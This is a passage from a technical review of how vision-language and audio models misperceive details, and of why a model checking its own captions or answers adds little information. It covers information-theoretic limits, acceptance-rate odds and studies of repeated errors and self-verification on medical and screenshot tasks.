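Audio models show an even wider gap between what they can recognise and what they write. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Verification Loop*, tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni on details of sound recordings. The models got 13.8% and 25.8% right when they had to fill in a missing detail themselves, but 67.0% and 75.0% when they could choose from a list of answers.

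Multiple choice is easier for anyone, and a model can sometimes pick the right option without listening. Ma and colleagues therefore played the models the wrong recordings for a subset of questions that depend on the audio. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 9.7% in one case and from 59.3% to 12.9% in the other. They conclude that the main problem is generating text, not hearing.

The control shows that the models were using the recordings, but not that they heard enough to name the details unaided, because telling a violin from a drum takes less information than identifying a violin with no options given. The scores with the wrong audio were very low partly because the selection had already removed questions that a model could answer without listening. Even with the right recording and a list of options, the models got more than 40% of this subset wrong, so mishearing may still be common.

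Their method, Self-Check Captioning, uses the models' better performance on multiple choice. The model writes several captions of a recording, then answers multiple-choice questions from the audio alone. Those answers help choose between the captions. Ma and colleagues used a related check to build their training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted each caption from a video with sound, then answered its own questions about the sound without the picture or the draft, so that the revised caption would be based on what was audible.

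### A correct list with a wrong total

Sometimes the model's own text already contains the right information. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) gave GPT-6.1 an artificial scene with 173 shapes of five types. The model had to list every shape with its position and then state how many there were of each type. Its list had 173 entries, each matching a different shape, but the counts it stated in the same response added up to 188.

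This was typical. Over 50 such scenes, GPT-6.1 produced 20 perfect lists, and 19 of them came with wrong counts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 39 once the researchers counted its "diamonds" as squares, and all 39 came with wrong counts. When the models wrote the list first, its length differed from the true total by an average of 0.04 shapes for GPT-6.1 and 0.02 for Sonnet 5.5. Their stated totals were off by 7.78 and 10.48.

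A program can count the entries instead. In the same responses, this reduced the error in the counts by 71% to 84%, without calling the model or processing the image again. The ostrich case is harder because the true count exists only in hidden states, which an ordinary user can't read.

Counting a list's entries by program only helps if the list is good. On aerial photographs and document pages, GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 listed 68% to 88% of the objects, and their stated counts were close to the length of their lists. Counting the entries made no difference for GPT-6.1 and reduced Sonnet 5.5's error by 13.5% and 19.9% on the two kinds of image. Gemini 3.8, at its lowest reasoning setting, often wrote broken lists for the artificial scenes, and counting their entries almost tripled its error.

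Comparing the two counts is therefore an easy diagnostic. If they differ widely, at least one of them is wrong. When the gap is small, recounting can't help much, but the count may still be wrong, since an object missing from the list will usually be missing from the total too.

### Training on details the model cannot make out

Evidence that information is missing tends to be less direct, because it is difficult to prove that a model has no trace of something. One piece comes from an experiment in which Min and colleagues fine-tuned two models, meaning that they trained them further, on 9,647 detailed captions written by people. They also fine-tuned the models on captions of the same images that ReflectCAP had generated. A third condition involved no training and simply put three human captions in the prompt as examples. Each cell gives precision and then coverage, in per cent:

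| Condition | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 68.3 / 57.9 | 64.1 / 54.9 |
| Three human captions in the prompt | 49.9 / 56.6 | 49.4 / 52.8 |
| Fine-tuned on human captions | 57.1 / 58.0 | 58.2 / 56.5 |
| Fine-tuned on ReflectCAP captions | 69.9 / 63.5 | 66.5 / 61.6 |

Training on accurate captions made the models less accurate. Min and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited perceptual capacity. Suppose a person writes that a plaque above a door is dated 1924, but the plaque is a blur in the visual tokens. Training still rewards the model for writing "1924". The model can learn from this that captions mention the year on a plaque, but not how to read the year, so it will make one up for the next image.

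The coverage figures support this explanation. Human captions raised coverage by only 0.1 and 1.6 points, while the ReflectCAP captions raised it by 5.6 and 6.7. If the models had already perceived the extra details and merely left them out, they should have learned from the human captions to include more.

The human captions also differ in style, and the prompt condition shows that imitation by itself can make a model much less precise. Three examples lowered the precision of both models by more than 14 points. GPT-4.1-mini lost only 1.7 points, which fits the idea that a model with better perception can imitate a detailed caption with fewer errors, though a better grasp of instructions would also explain it.

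### What the encoder passes on

*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) examines the projector directly and finds that its conversion can lose visual details needed for a correct answer.

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares how well models with and without a vision encoder predict the text that accompanies an image. On real images, the encoder lowered the prediction error by 0.60 nats, which makes the correct next token about 1.8 times as probable on average. When the experimenters scrambled the arrangement of the images, this advantage almost disappeared on five of six image types. The encoder helped by capturing layout, above all by letting the model read text.

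The model without an encoder received the pixels, but it didn't learn to extract the layout from them in 40 billion tokens of training. Larger models without an encoder, including Gemma 4 12B, do learn this. A detail can therefore be in the pixels but unavailable to a model that hasn't learned to extract it.

Some questions seem too hard for a whole generation of models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), before an update added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed 461 of 2,876 questions (16.0%) in all three attempts. Counting was especially hard, with accuracies between 4.6% and 27.5%. Missing information is a natural explanation for 24 failures on the same question, although a strong expectation shared by all the models could produce the same result.

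### How much of the error is perceptual

When researchers sort wrong answers by cause, perception usually accounts for most of them. *From Seeing to Thinking* examined Qwen3-VL-8B on three sets of maths questions with pictures and attributed 86.9% of its wrong answers to perception errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the errors, so the figure depends on how well that model could spot a misreading.

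Newer and stronger models still have this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. The exact share depends on the choice of questions, since each group of four was developed from one that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly. The top five models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

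*Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a harder test in which Scale Labs and the startup Elorian asked 25 models about unspoken cues in pictures and videos, such as who in a room holds authority. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Scale Labs attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to vision and 5% to logic, though "vision" here includes failing to notice that a glance or a posture matters. Longer reasoning didn't help, and cropping had little effect, so a shortage of visual tokens is unlikely to be the main cause.

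These percentages don't distinguish missing information from unused information. A model that answers "two" for a three-legged ostrich has made a perception error by most definitions, whether or not its hidden states contained the third leg. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports PerceptionBench scores for 16 models, which are weak evidence that either can occur without the other. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest overall score, 59.7%, but gets only 26.9% in the hallucination category. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 52.0% overall and 50.6% in that category.

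The studies that try to separate the two kinds of error suggest that in around half of them the model sees the detail but misreports it. Zhou and colleagues could read the true count in 50% to 62% of the answers that followed expectation, and the models in CLOSE rejected 44% to 62% of their own hallucinated objects. These studies tested legs on an animal and whole objects in a scene, which are fairly easy to see. A model could probably correct a smaller share of its errors by itself when they involve the small details that a merge step adds.

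## Why a second look by the same model adds little information

Suppose a dark shape on a distant windowsill is a cat in some photographs and a flowerpot in others, and both kinds of photograph produce the same visual tokens. If 30% of the shapes are cats, a model that always writes "flowerpot" is wrong 30% of the time, and no checking prompt can lower that figure. A second call may give a different answer because models choose their words partly at random, but the change is equally likely whether the shape is a cat or a flowerpot.

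### An upper limit on what a check can add

Information theory turns this into a general limit. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. Let Y be the truth about some detail, X the photograph, T the visual tokens and R the text that the model writes. They form a chain in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it:

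Y → X → T → R

The data processing inequality states that information about Y can only stay the same or shrink along such a chain:

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X)

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version in which T is the model's internal representation of its input. The result holds for any architecture and model size, and for anything computed from the output, such as an extracted answer. It also holds when the model rereads the visual tokens while writing, because T includes everything about the input that the model can access at that stage.

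A check produces a draft D and then a verdict V. The draft comes from T, and the verdict comes from T and the draft. It follows that

I(Y; V | D) ≤ I(Y; T) − I(Y; D)

The left side is the information the verdict adds for someone who has already read the draft. The right side is the information in the tokens that the draft doesn't already convey. In the windowsill example, the tokens contain nothing that distinguishes cats from flowerpots, so the right side is zero. A check can help only when the right side is positive, meaning the tokens contain something the draft failed to convey, as with the three-legged ostrich in the previous section.

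Longer reasoning before the verdict doesn't raise the limit. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves this for a model trying to infer a pupil's misconception from a single algebra answer. Reasoning generated from that answer alone can't add information about the misconception, but a new answer from the pupil can. Whether longer reasoning makes the model overconfident is a separate empirical question.

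The inequality limits what a model can learn from its input, and a model may fall well short of that limit. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains that more computation can improve access to information that is already there. Comparing a caption with an image is one such computation. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that probes of the last layers could predict almost perfectly whether an image and its caption matched. A merge call has both in its input, so the model may detect a mismatch that did not affect the draft. The probes don't show that the model acts on this information, and they can only detect mismatches that are present in the visual tokens.

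New input can raise the limit, but Majumdar shows that it does so only if it contains information about the answer that the original input lacks. Captions that the model wrote from the same image add no such information, no matter how many are in the prompt.

In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) apply the inequality to changes in the image. Enlarging the picture the model already receives, or drawing a grid or labels on it, adds no information about the objects in it. A crop from the original file can add some. One architectural drawing in their tests measures 11,236 × 7,698 pixels. When the whole drawing must fit into 2,500 tokens, its symbols shrink from 74 pixels to about 13, less than half the width of a token. Enlarging the shrunken drawing can't restore the lost strokes, but it can help the model use those that survived, because each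 symbol then covers more tokens. With the pixels unchanged, Gemini 3.8's recall of targets 8 pixels wide was 44%, 54% and 71% at its three settings for the number of tokens per image.

A second call with more tokens or a different crop therefore has a new T and a new limit. ReflectCAP's merge call uses the same view of the image as the two drafts, so the same limit applies.

### How much an acceptance is worth

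For most details the tokens contain some information, and the verdict passes on part of it. How much an acceptance is worth depends on two rates:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate for true claims / acceptance rate for false claims)

The checker is equally likely to accept the claim "there is a cat on the windowsill" whether it is true or false. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so acceptance gives no information about whether the claim is true, even if the checker rejects nine claims in ten.

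Suppose 200 of 300 claims are true, so the odds that a claim is true are 2 to 1. A checker that accepts 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones passes 190 true and 85 false claims. The ratio of its acceptance rates is 1.12, and the share of true claims rises only from 67% to 69%. A checker with acceptance rates of 90% and 30% passes 180 true and 30 false claims. Its ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 6 to 1, so 86% of the accepted claims are true.

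The permissive checker's rejections are more informative than its acceptances. It rejects 10 true and 15 false claims, so 60% of the rejected claims are false, compared with 33% of all claims. But it rejects only 25 of the 300 claims, and its verdicts overall remove about 2% of the uncertainty about which claims are true, compared with about 30% for the stricter checker.

Real checks can be as weak as the permissive one. The averages that Jin and colleagues report for plain self-verification on five sets of medical questions imply ratios between 1.05 and 1.29. Even the highest would raise a claim's chance of being true only from 67% to 72%.

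A model that has accepted a false claim once is likely to accept it again for the same reason, so each further acceptance by the same checker adds less evidence. Ten acceptances at a likelihood ratio of 1.12 would multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 3 only if the verdicts were independent.

### Random errors and persistent errors

In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi and colleagues use a simple model of how objects get into a report. For a given model, prompt, settings and view of the image, each real object has a fixed chance q of being reported in any one call. Each false object that the model might report also has its own q. Given these chances, repeated calls are independent of each other.

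An object appears in two calls with probability q². Averaging over many objects, the share of objects from the first call that a second call confirms is

h = E[q²] / E[q]

where E stands for the average. There is one such rate for true objects, h₊, and another for false ones, h₋. The formula can also be written as E[q] + Var(q)/E[q], which shows that the rate depends on how unevenly the chances are spread. These three invented models each make 20 errors in an average draft:

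| False objects the model might report | Errors in one draft | Share that a second draft repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with q = 0.2 | 20 | 20% |
| 20 with q = 0.9 and 80 with q = 0.025 | 20 | 81% |
| 20 with q = 1 | 20 | 100% |

Repetition works very well on the first model and not at all on the third, but you can't tell the two apart from a single draft. Shi and colleagues give an example with 20 real objects that always appear and 80 possible false ones that each appear with probability q = 0.2. One call contains 16 errors on average. If the errors are independent across calls, keeping only the objects that appear in all three calls reduces this to 80 × 0.2³ = 0.64. If the model instead made the same 16 errors every time, all 16 would remain.

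If a model always sees a blurred shape as a cat, that error has a q close to 1, while a wrong word it happened to pick once has a low q. Comparing drafts therefore removes chance errors but keeps misperceptions. Many errors are closer to the persistent kind. In Shi and colleagues' tests on screenshots, a second call repeated 64% to 83% of a model's wrong clicks.

The same logic applies to omissions. If each call mentions an object with probability q, the chance that all K calls miss it is (1 − q)^K. After five calls, that is 3% for an object with q = 0.5 and 90% for one with q = 0.02, so more drafts do little to recover objects the model nearly always overlooks.

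If a different call B does the confirming, where B may use another model, prompt or view, the rate becomes

h = E[q_A × q_B] / E[q_A]

How much B's check adds depends on whether B makes the same errors as A, which B's overall accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose A and B each report their own 20 false objects every time. If only four of those objects are on both lists, B confirms 20% of A's errors. If all 20 are, B confirms every error.

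The partner also has to confirm what is true. When a program deletes everything that B doesn't confirm, the number of errors falls by

(false objects) × (1 − h₋) − (true objects) × (1 − h₊)

provided that no remaining entry can stand in for a deleted one. Shi and colleagues work this out for a report with 100 true and 10 false objects. With confirmation rates of 95% and 85%, deletion removes 1.5 false objects and 5 true ones, so the report ends up with 3.5 more errors. A partner that confirms 50% of the true objects and none of the false ones separates them far better, but it costs 50 true objects to remove 10 false ones.

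Both confirmation formulas assume that the second call describes the image without access to the first answer. Shi and colleagues point out that the case is different when a reviewing call receives the first answer as part of its input, as ReflectCAP's merge call does. Having the claim in the prompt could make the model more likely to repeat it, but it could also help the model catch an error. In CLOSE, models asked directly about an object they had hallucinated in their own caption often rejected it. The two acceptance rates of a merge step therefore can't be calculated from how often drafts repeat each other and have to be measured.

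When Shi and colleagues had models edit their own drafts with the same view of the image, the models kept true and false entries at nearly the same rate. The edits brought no net gain on screenshots, but two of three models improved on photographs with many objects to count. The paper does not explain why.

### A merge with numbers

This invented merge shows the effect of the two checkers from the odds example. The base caption contains 40 claims, 36 of them true, and the merge keeps all 40. The detail caption offers 12 new claims, 8 of them true. The F1 calculation assumes that the photograph has 60 details worth mentioning and that every true claim covers one of them. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions of claims.

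| Version | True claims added | False claims added | Share of additions that are true | Final precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base caption only | 0 | 0 | – | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge without a check | 8 | 4 | 67% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Check with rates of 95% and 85% | 7.6 | 3.4 | 69% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| Check with rates of 90% and 30% | 7.2 | 1.2 | 86% | 89.3% | 79.7% |

The permissive check removes one claim on average, which is slightly more likely to be false than true. Precision rises by less than a point compared with no check, and F1 doesn't change. An effect this small would be hard to detect in ReflectCAP's published results, where precision also depends on the avoid notes and how the model words its captions.

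The stricter check removes most of the false additions, but precision still ends up below the base caption's 90% because only 86% of the accepted additions are true. To raise precision above 90%, more than 90% of the accepted additions would have to be true, which means odds above 9 to 1. The odds before the check are 2 to 1, so it would have to accept true claims more than 4.5 times as often as false ones. If it accepted 90% of true claims, it would have to accept fewer than 20% of false ones.

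Seven more correct details may justify lower precision, depending on how much a false claim matters compared with a missing one.

### When adding a claim pays

Let c_FP be the cost of a false claim (a "false positive") and c_FN the cost of an omission (a "false negative"). If a new claim is true with probability p, adding it risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and leaving it out risks p × c_FN. Adding pays when the second is larger, which means

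p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a hallucination is as bad as an omission, accepting additions is worthwhile when more than 50% of them are true, and all three merges in the table meet that threshold. If a hallucination is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. Accepted additions are true 69% of the time with the permissive check and 86% with the stricter one, so only the stricter check meets the higher threshold.

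The total penalties lead to the same conclusion. Each omission among the eight true additions counts as 1, and each false addition counts as 3. Adding nothing has a penalty of 8, because all eight true details are missing, and adding everything has a penalty of 12. The permissive check's penalty is 0.4 + 3 × 3.4 = 10.6, and the stricter one's is 0.8 + 3 × 1.2 = 4.4. A developer with these priorities and only the permissive check should skip the merge and publish the base caption.

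Combining the cost rule with the odds formula gives the checker that a merge needs:

odds before × (acceptance rate for true claims / acceptance rate for false claims) > c_FP / c_FN

With odds of 2 to 1 and a cost ratio of 3, the acceptance ratio must exceed 1.5, and none of the averages from Jin and colleagues' medical questions does.

Shi and colleagues derive the same threshold for deletion. Removing a group of claims lowers the total penalty when the amount of correct content lost per deleted claim is below c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). This ratio can be lower than the share of deleted claims that are true, because some claims are duplicates. If a caption mentions the open window twice, deleting one mention loses no content. For the same reason, p for additions is the chance that a claim is both true and new.

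They tested the threshold on lists of objects, weighting both kinds of error equally and using 54 pairings of a first call with a confirming call. On photographs of shop shelves, at most 39% of the entries deleted in any pairing were correct matches, and deletion always reduced errors. On photographs of many similar objects, where models tend to miss some, 39% to 90% were correct matches, and deletion increased errors in seven of nine pairings. Five labelled images correctly predicted whether deletion would help on the remaining images in 83% of trials. A rule of thumb that needs no labels, deleting except on the photographs where models tend to miss objects, was right in 85%, and combining the two methods was right in 87%.

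The bar for raising F1 is much lower. Deleting claims raises F1 only if the share of them that is correct is below half the caption's current F1. By the same algebra, adding claims raises F1 if the share that is both true and new is above half the current F1. The base caption above has an F1 of 72%, so the bar is 36%, and additions can raise F1 even when most of them are false. The plain captions in the ReflectCAP tests had F1 scores from 59.1% to 75.7%, which would put the bar at about 30% to 38%. These figures are approximate because those tests measure coverage with separate questions. Even so, the higher F1 of all eight models is no evidence that the check worked.

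### What a model's outputs can prove

Shi and colleagues prove that, without labels, a developer cannot in general recognise a reliable caption from the outputs alone, even when ten drafts agree. The apartment block from the first section has 15 windows, but the model counts 14 because two of them merge in the visual tokens. Suppose a second block really has 14. If the model produces the same outputs with the same probabilities for both buildings, any rule that uses only those outputs must accept a report of 14 windows equally often for both, so it cannot reliably accept the correct report and reject the wrong one.

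The outputs may also differ slightly, because the model occasionally notices the extra window. If each call mentions it with a probability of at most ϑ, whatever the earlier calls contained, and the window doesn't otherwise affect the outputs, then over K calls

acceptance rate for the wrong report ≥ acceptance rate for the correct report − K × ϑ

With ϑ = 1% and five calls, the two rates can differ by at most five percentage points, so a rule that accepts the correct report 95% of the time must accept the wrong one at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to choosing between two reports, because two scenes can produce the same outputs even when a different report is better in each.

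Disagreement is more informative, since two drafts that contradict each other can't both be right, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

The proof depends on such pairs of scenes being possible, so it fails under assumptions that rule them out. One such assumption is that every object of interest has some minimum chance of being mentioned in each call. If that minimum is 10%, any given object has at least a 95% chance of being mentioned at least once in 29 calls. But the assumption is hard to justify for a window that has merged with its neighbour.

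Another assumption is that several checkers make nearly independent errors. Shi and colleagues note that some methods rely on this assumption to estimate classifiers' accuracy from how much they agree. These methods are poorly suited to repeated calls to one model, because the calls share the model's persistent errors.

A developer can also measure a checker's acceptance rates on labelled images and assume they carry over to new ones. The odds formula then gives the average share of accepted claims that are true. It gives the same probability for the dark shape on the windowsill whether the shape is a cat or a flowerpot.

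## How often models accept their own misperceptions

No study appears to have measured how often a caption merge accepts false claims. The closest evidence comes from tests in which a model answers a question about an image and then judges its own answer. The largest is VeriMap, an audit in which Jin and colleagues gave six models about 5,300 questions on medical images.

### Wrong answers to medical questions

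The questions come from five existing collections and cover, for example, which organ a scan shows, whether it contains a certain finding, or which side the finding is on. All six models are small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and anyone can download them. Three are general-purpose and three are medical (Lingshu, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision).

Each model first answered the questions. A text-only language model then marked the answers against the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with its marking on 98 of 100 samples. Finally, each model judged each of its own answers in a fresh conversation. It received the image, the question and the answer, with no reference answer and no hint that the answer was its own, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect".

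On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The table gives the results by model, in per cent, averaged over the five collections. The last column follows from the other two:

| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5 | 56.9 | 70.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8 | 56.7 | 80.2 |
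| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4 | 52.9 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9 | 53.2 | 93.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9 | 52.7 | 97.2 |

Phi-4-Multimodal accepts half as many wrong answers as HuatuoGPT-Vision, but it also rejects more than a third of the right ones. In every row, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are within 18 points of each other. The models differ much more in how often they accept answers overall than in how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Medical training brought no clear advantage, since two of the three specialised models have the lowest balanced accuracy.

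Medical images are unusually hard. In a smaller comparison with five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images. Subtracting that from the 71% average gives roughly 37% to 49%, close to the 38% to 56% of hallucinated objects that the models in CLOSE accepted when asked about them separately. The estimate is crude because the comparison used samples of the benchmarks, and everyday and medical benchmarks differ in more than their subject. A merge step also has to check small details, such as the relative height of a chicken, which are probably harder to verify than the presence of a chair.

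### Own errors and other models' errors

A model that accepts most wrong answers may simply accept most answers. To test whether models are especially prone to accept their own errors, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, again without saying which model had written each answer. The models gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that accounts for two simpler explanations. Some verifiers accept more wrong answers whoever wrote them, and some models write wrong answers that every verifier is more likely to accept. After adjusting for both, they estimated how much the odds of accepting a wrong answer increase when the verifier wrote it. They report this as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no effect.

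All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a verifier accepted another model's wrong answer half the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted a comparable wrong answer of its own about 70% of the time, and 8.53 would mean about 90%.

Jin and colleagues tested whether this was just a general preference for familiar answers, right or wrong, using 1,200 answers, half of which were right. On average, the models accepted their own right answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. The preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0).

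That average depends heavily on one model. The difference was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B and averaged 3.3 points for the other five, two of which had a slightly stronger preference for their own right answers than for their own wrong ones. So most of the own-error effect may come from a broader tendency of models to agree with themselves. This could happen if a verifier just answers the question again, since it will then agree with its own earlier answer more often than with another model's, whether that answer was right or wrong.

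### Changing the image or hiding the answer

Jin and colleagues also tested two common explanations for false acceptance, namely that the verifier attends too little to the image and that the proposed answer misleads it.

The first test replaced the image with the most similar other image from the same collection, where possible one that went with the same type of question. The question and the proposed answer stayed the same. After the swap, 66.4% of the false acceptances and 70.4% of the acceptances of right answers remained.

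About a third of the acceptances disappeared when the image was changed, so the models were not ignoring it completely. But right and wrong acceptances disappeared at almost the same rate, so the image did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of the surviving acceptances could be reasonable, because a similar scan may show the same finding. Pooling all the sampled cases gives 74.3% and 79.6%, a slightly larger but still small gap.

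A small test gave no sign that the models' main difficulty was finding the right part of the image. Jin and colleagues took 42 images on which annotators had already drawn a box around the relevant region, and either marked that region or cropped the image to it. Marking it reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4 points. Cropping reduced the acceptance of right answers more than that of wrong ones, by 23.8 points compared with 13.7. Neither change in the gap between right and wrong answers was statistically significant with so few images, and a larger test might still show a benefit.

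In the second test, the models answered each question again without seeing the proposed answer. If the proposed answer had misled models that could otherwise read the image correctly, hiding it should have led them to the right answer. Instead, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, 8.3% became right, 75.7% repeated the error or stayed compatible with it, and 16.0% turned into a different error or remained unclear. Even on questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would correct half of the errors, the models corrected only 13.9%.

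The proposed answer therefore can't have caused most of the errors. The model first made them with no earlier answer to follow, and it usually made them again under the same conditions.

However, a proposed answer can make a check more lenient. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted one answer but gave a different one when it answered the question afresh. The model accepted both answers in 187 cases (73%) when it judged them separately. In 68 of the 255 cases, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and the model accepted both in 63 of those. A fixed misperception can't explain this, because a model that wrongly sees a fracture should reject "no fracture". The test covers only Phi-4-Multimodal, but that was the strictest of the six models.

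Another experiment almost entirely removed the need for perception. It used 40 medical images, each with one annotated box, and statements about whether the centre of the box was in the left or right half of the image, or the upper or lower half. Half of the statements were true. Five models judged 54.8% of them correctly, counting only clear verdicts. They reached 60.4% when the prompt also contained the coordinate that settles the question, and 52.9% when it contained the coordinate on the other axis instead, which was equally accurate but irrelevant.

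Once the prompt includes the horizontal coordinate, a model can tell left from right by comparing it with the middle of the image. These models accept false statements even then, which is a failure to use evidence, so the 71% false acceptance rate does not measure misperception alone. Jin and colleagues conclude that a check needs the particular observation that decides the case. Their more explicit method, MirageCheck, is based on this idea.

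### Errors that come back

Larger and newer models also repeat their errors. Shi and colleagues gave three commercial models a screenshot and an instruction, and asked each for the point where a user should click. On 260 of these tasks, they compared a first call with a second, independent call to the same model. They counted an error as repeated if the two wrong points were no farther apart than 1.5% of the screenshot's longer side.

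| Model | Tasks missed by the first call | Errors repeated by the second call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 8.9% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17.3% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% | 73% |

GPT-6.1, the most accurate model, repeated the largest share of its errors (19 of 23). A stronger model may make fewer random errors, so a larger share of its remaining errors comes from persistent misperceptions. But with so few errors, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

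Zooming in helps with some of these errors. In a separate set of 600 tasks, GPT-6.1 first clicked on the full screenshot, then clicked again on an enlarged crop around that point, and missed 82 targets. When Shi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, the second attempt hit 18% of those 82 targets, and a third hit 7.5% of the remainder, leaving 62 targets that the model missed all three times.

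A model's omissions are even more persistent. On photographs, aerial images and document pages, 76% to 99% of the objects missing from one list were missing from every repeated list, depending on the model and the type of image. On screens the range was 73% to 94%.

Persistence varied more for false objects than for real ones. Shi and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if a model reports every object with the same probability and 1 if it reports each object always or never. The correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 for real objects and from 0.23 to 0.93 for false ones. In some settings, many false objects appear by chance and a second draft would expose them, while in others nearly all of them reappear.

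These results and the draft-editing test in the previous section are the only ones in this report from frontier models of late 2026. The editing test is closer to a merge step than a repeated click is, but it used lists of objects rather than captions.

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, traced errors to individual items on a screen. They used simulated Chinese phone apps, so the exact contents of each screen were known. They gave half-size screenshots to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and asked it to list every button, icon and piece of text. An item counted as misread if the model left it out or got its text or state wrong.

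On new tasks, 93.2% of the model's errors were on items it had already misread in earlier sessions, although these items made up only 36% of what it read. It was therefore about 24 times as likely to misread one of these items as any other. When it misread the same piece of text twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time, so comparing the two readings would have exposed almost none of those errors.

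Xu and Wang also calculated how often misreadings would recur if errors struck independently at the same rate:

| Reader | Misreadings that recurred | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with random word choice | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B on full-size screenshots | 77.7% | 24.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.7% | 77.6% |

The effect is much weaker for InternVL3-8B, which comes from a different model family. That model left out most items on the screen, so most of its errors would have recurred even if they had been independent. Its 89.7% recurrence rate therefore reflects its poor performance on the task more than persistent blind spots.

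The set-up also makes misreadings more likely to repeat. The simulator draws the same screen identically each time, and except in the second row the model always picks the most probable next token, so it reads identical screenshots identically. Random sampling removes part of this effect, but misreadings still recurred about twice as often as they would if errors were independent.

Training a model on the right answers can correct persistent errors. Xu and Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter reader further on about 2,000 screenshots with correct lists of their contents. An agent that relied on the retrained reader completed 80.9% of new phone tasks, compared with 55.6% when the same number of screenshots was used to train the agent instead. Much of the gain came from familiarity with particular screens, since looking up the correct list for screens from the training set achieved 70% of it.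 But the retrained reader also made fewer errors on screens it had never seen, so at least some of the missing details must have been recoverable from the screenshots. The correct lists came from the simulator, and a model that checks its own caption has no comparable source of correct answers.

### Choosing an answer with and without the image

If a verifier relies on the image, it should do worse without it. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, whose developers had trained them to reason at length. Such models sometimes interrupt a solution to correct themselves, which is the "aha moment" of the title. Each model wrote four or eight answers to a question and then picked the best one, either with the image or from the text alone. The questions came from one set of geometry problems and a broader set of visual maths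 problems.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the models verified about equally well on average with and without the image, although the paper concludes that they did better without it. Across 20 comparisons (five models, two sets of questions and two numbers of answers), leaving out the image gave better results in ten, worse results in nine and the same result in one. The average difference was only about 0.1 points, but individual differences ranged from 7.3 points in favour of the image to 4.5 points against it.

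This fits the image-swap test in VeriMap, where the image changed many verdicts without making them much more reliable. A model can also judge a maths answer by whether its reasoning is consistent, which doesn't require the image if the solution states the relevant lengths and angles. A caption offers fewer such clues, since it can get a bicycle's colour wrong without any inconsistency in the text.

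Wu and colleagues also compared the model's choice with a majority vote among the same answers. The vote was more accurate in 19 of 20 cases and beat the choice made with the image by an average of 7.6 points. VLAA-Thinker-3B accounts for much of that gap. It got 44.2% of the geometry problems right with a single answer but only 27.5% when it chose from four, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a tendency to solve the problem again when asked to pick a response. Without this model, the average advantage of voting is still 4.7 points.

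Asking these models to judge their solutions helped less than taking a vote among the answers, but a vote can't correct a misread angle that all the solutions share.

### Planted errors

Models do considerably better at finding errors that someone else has inserted. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short text, and altered them by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail that neither the picture nor the text supports. They then gave six vision-language models the picture and asked them to find the errors. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three were open, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

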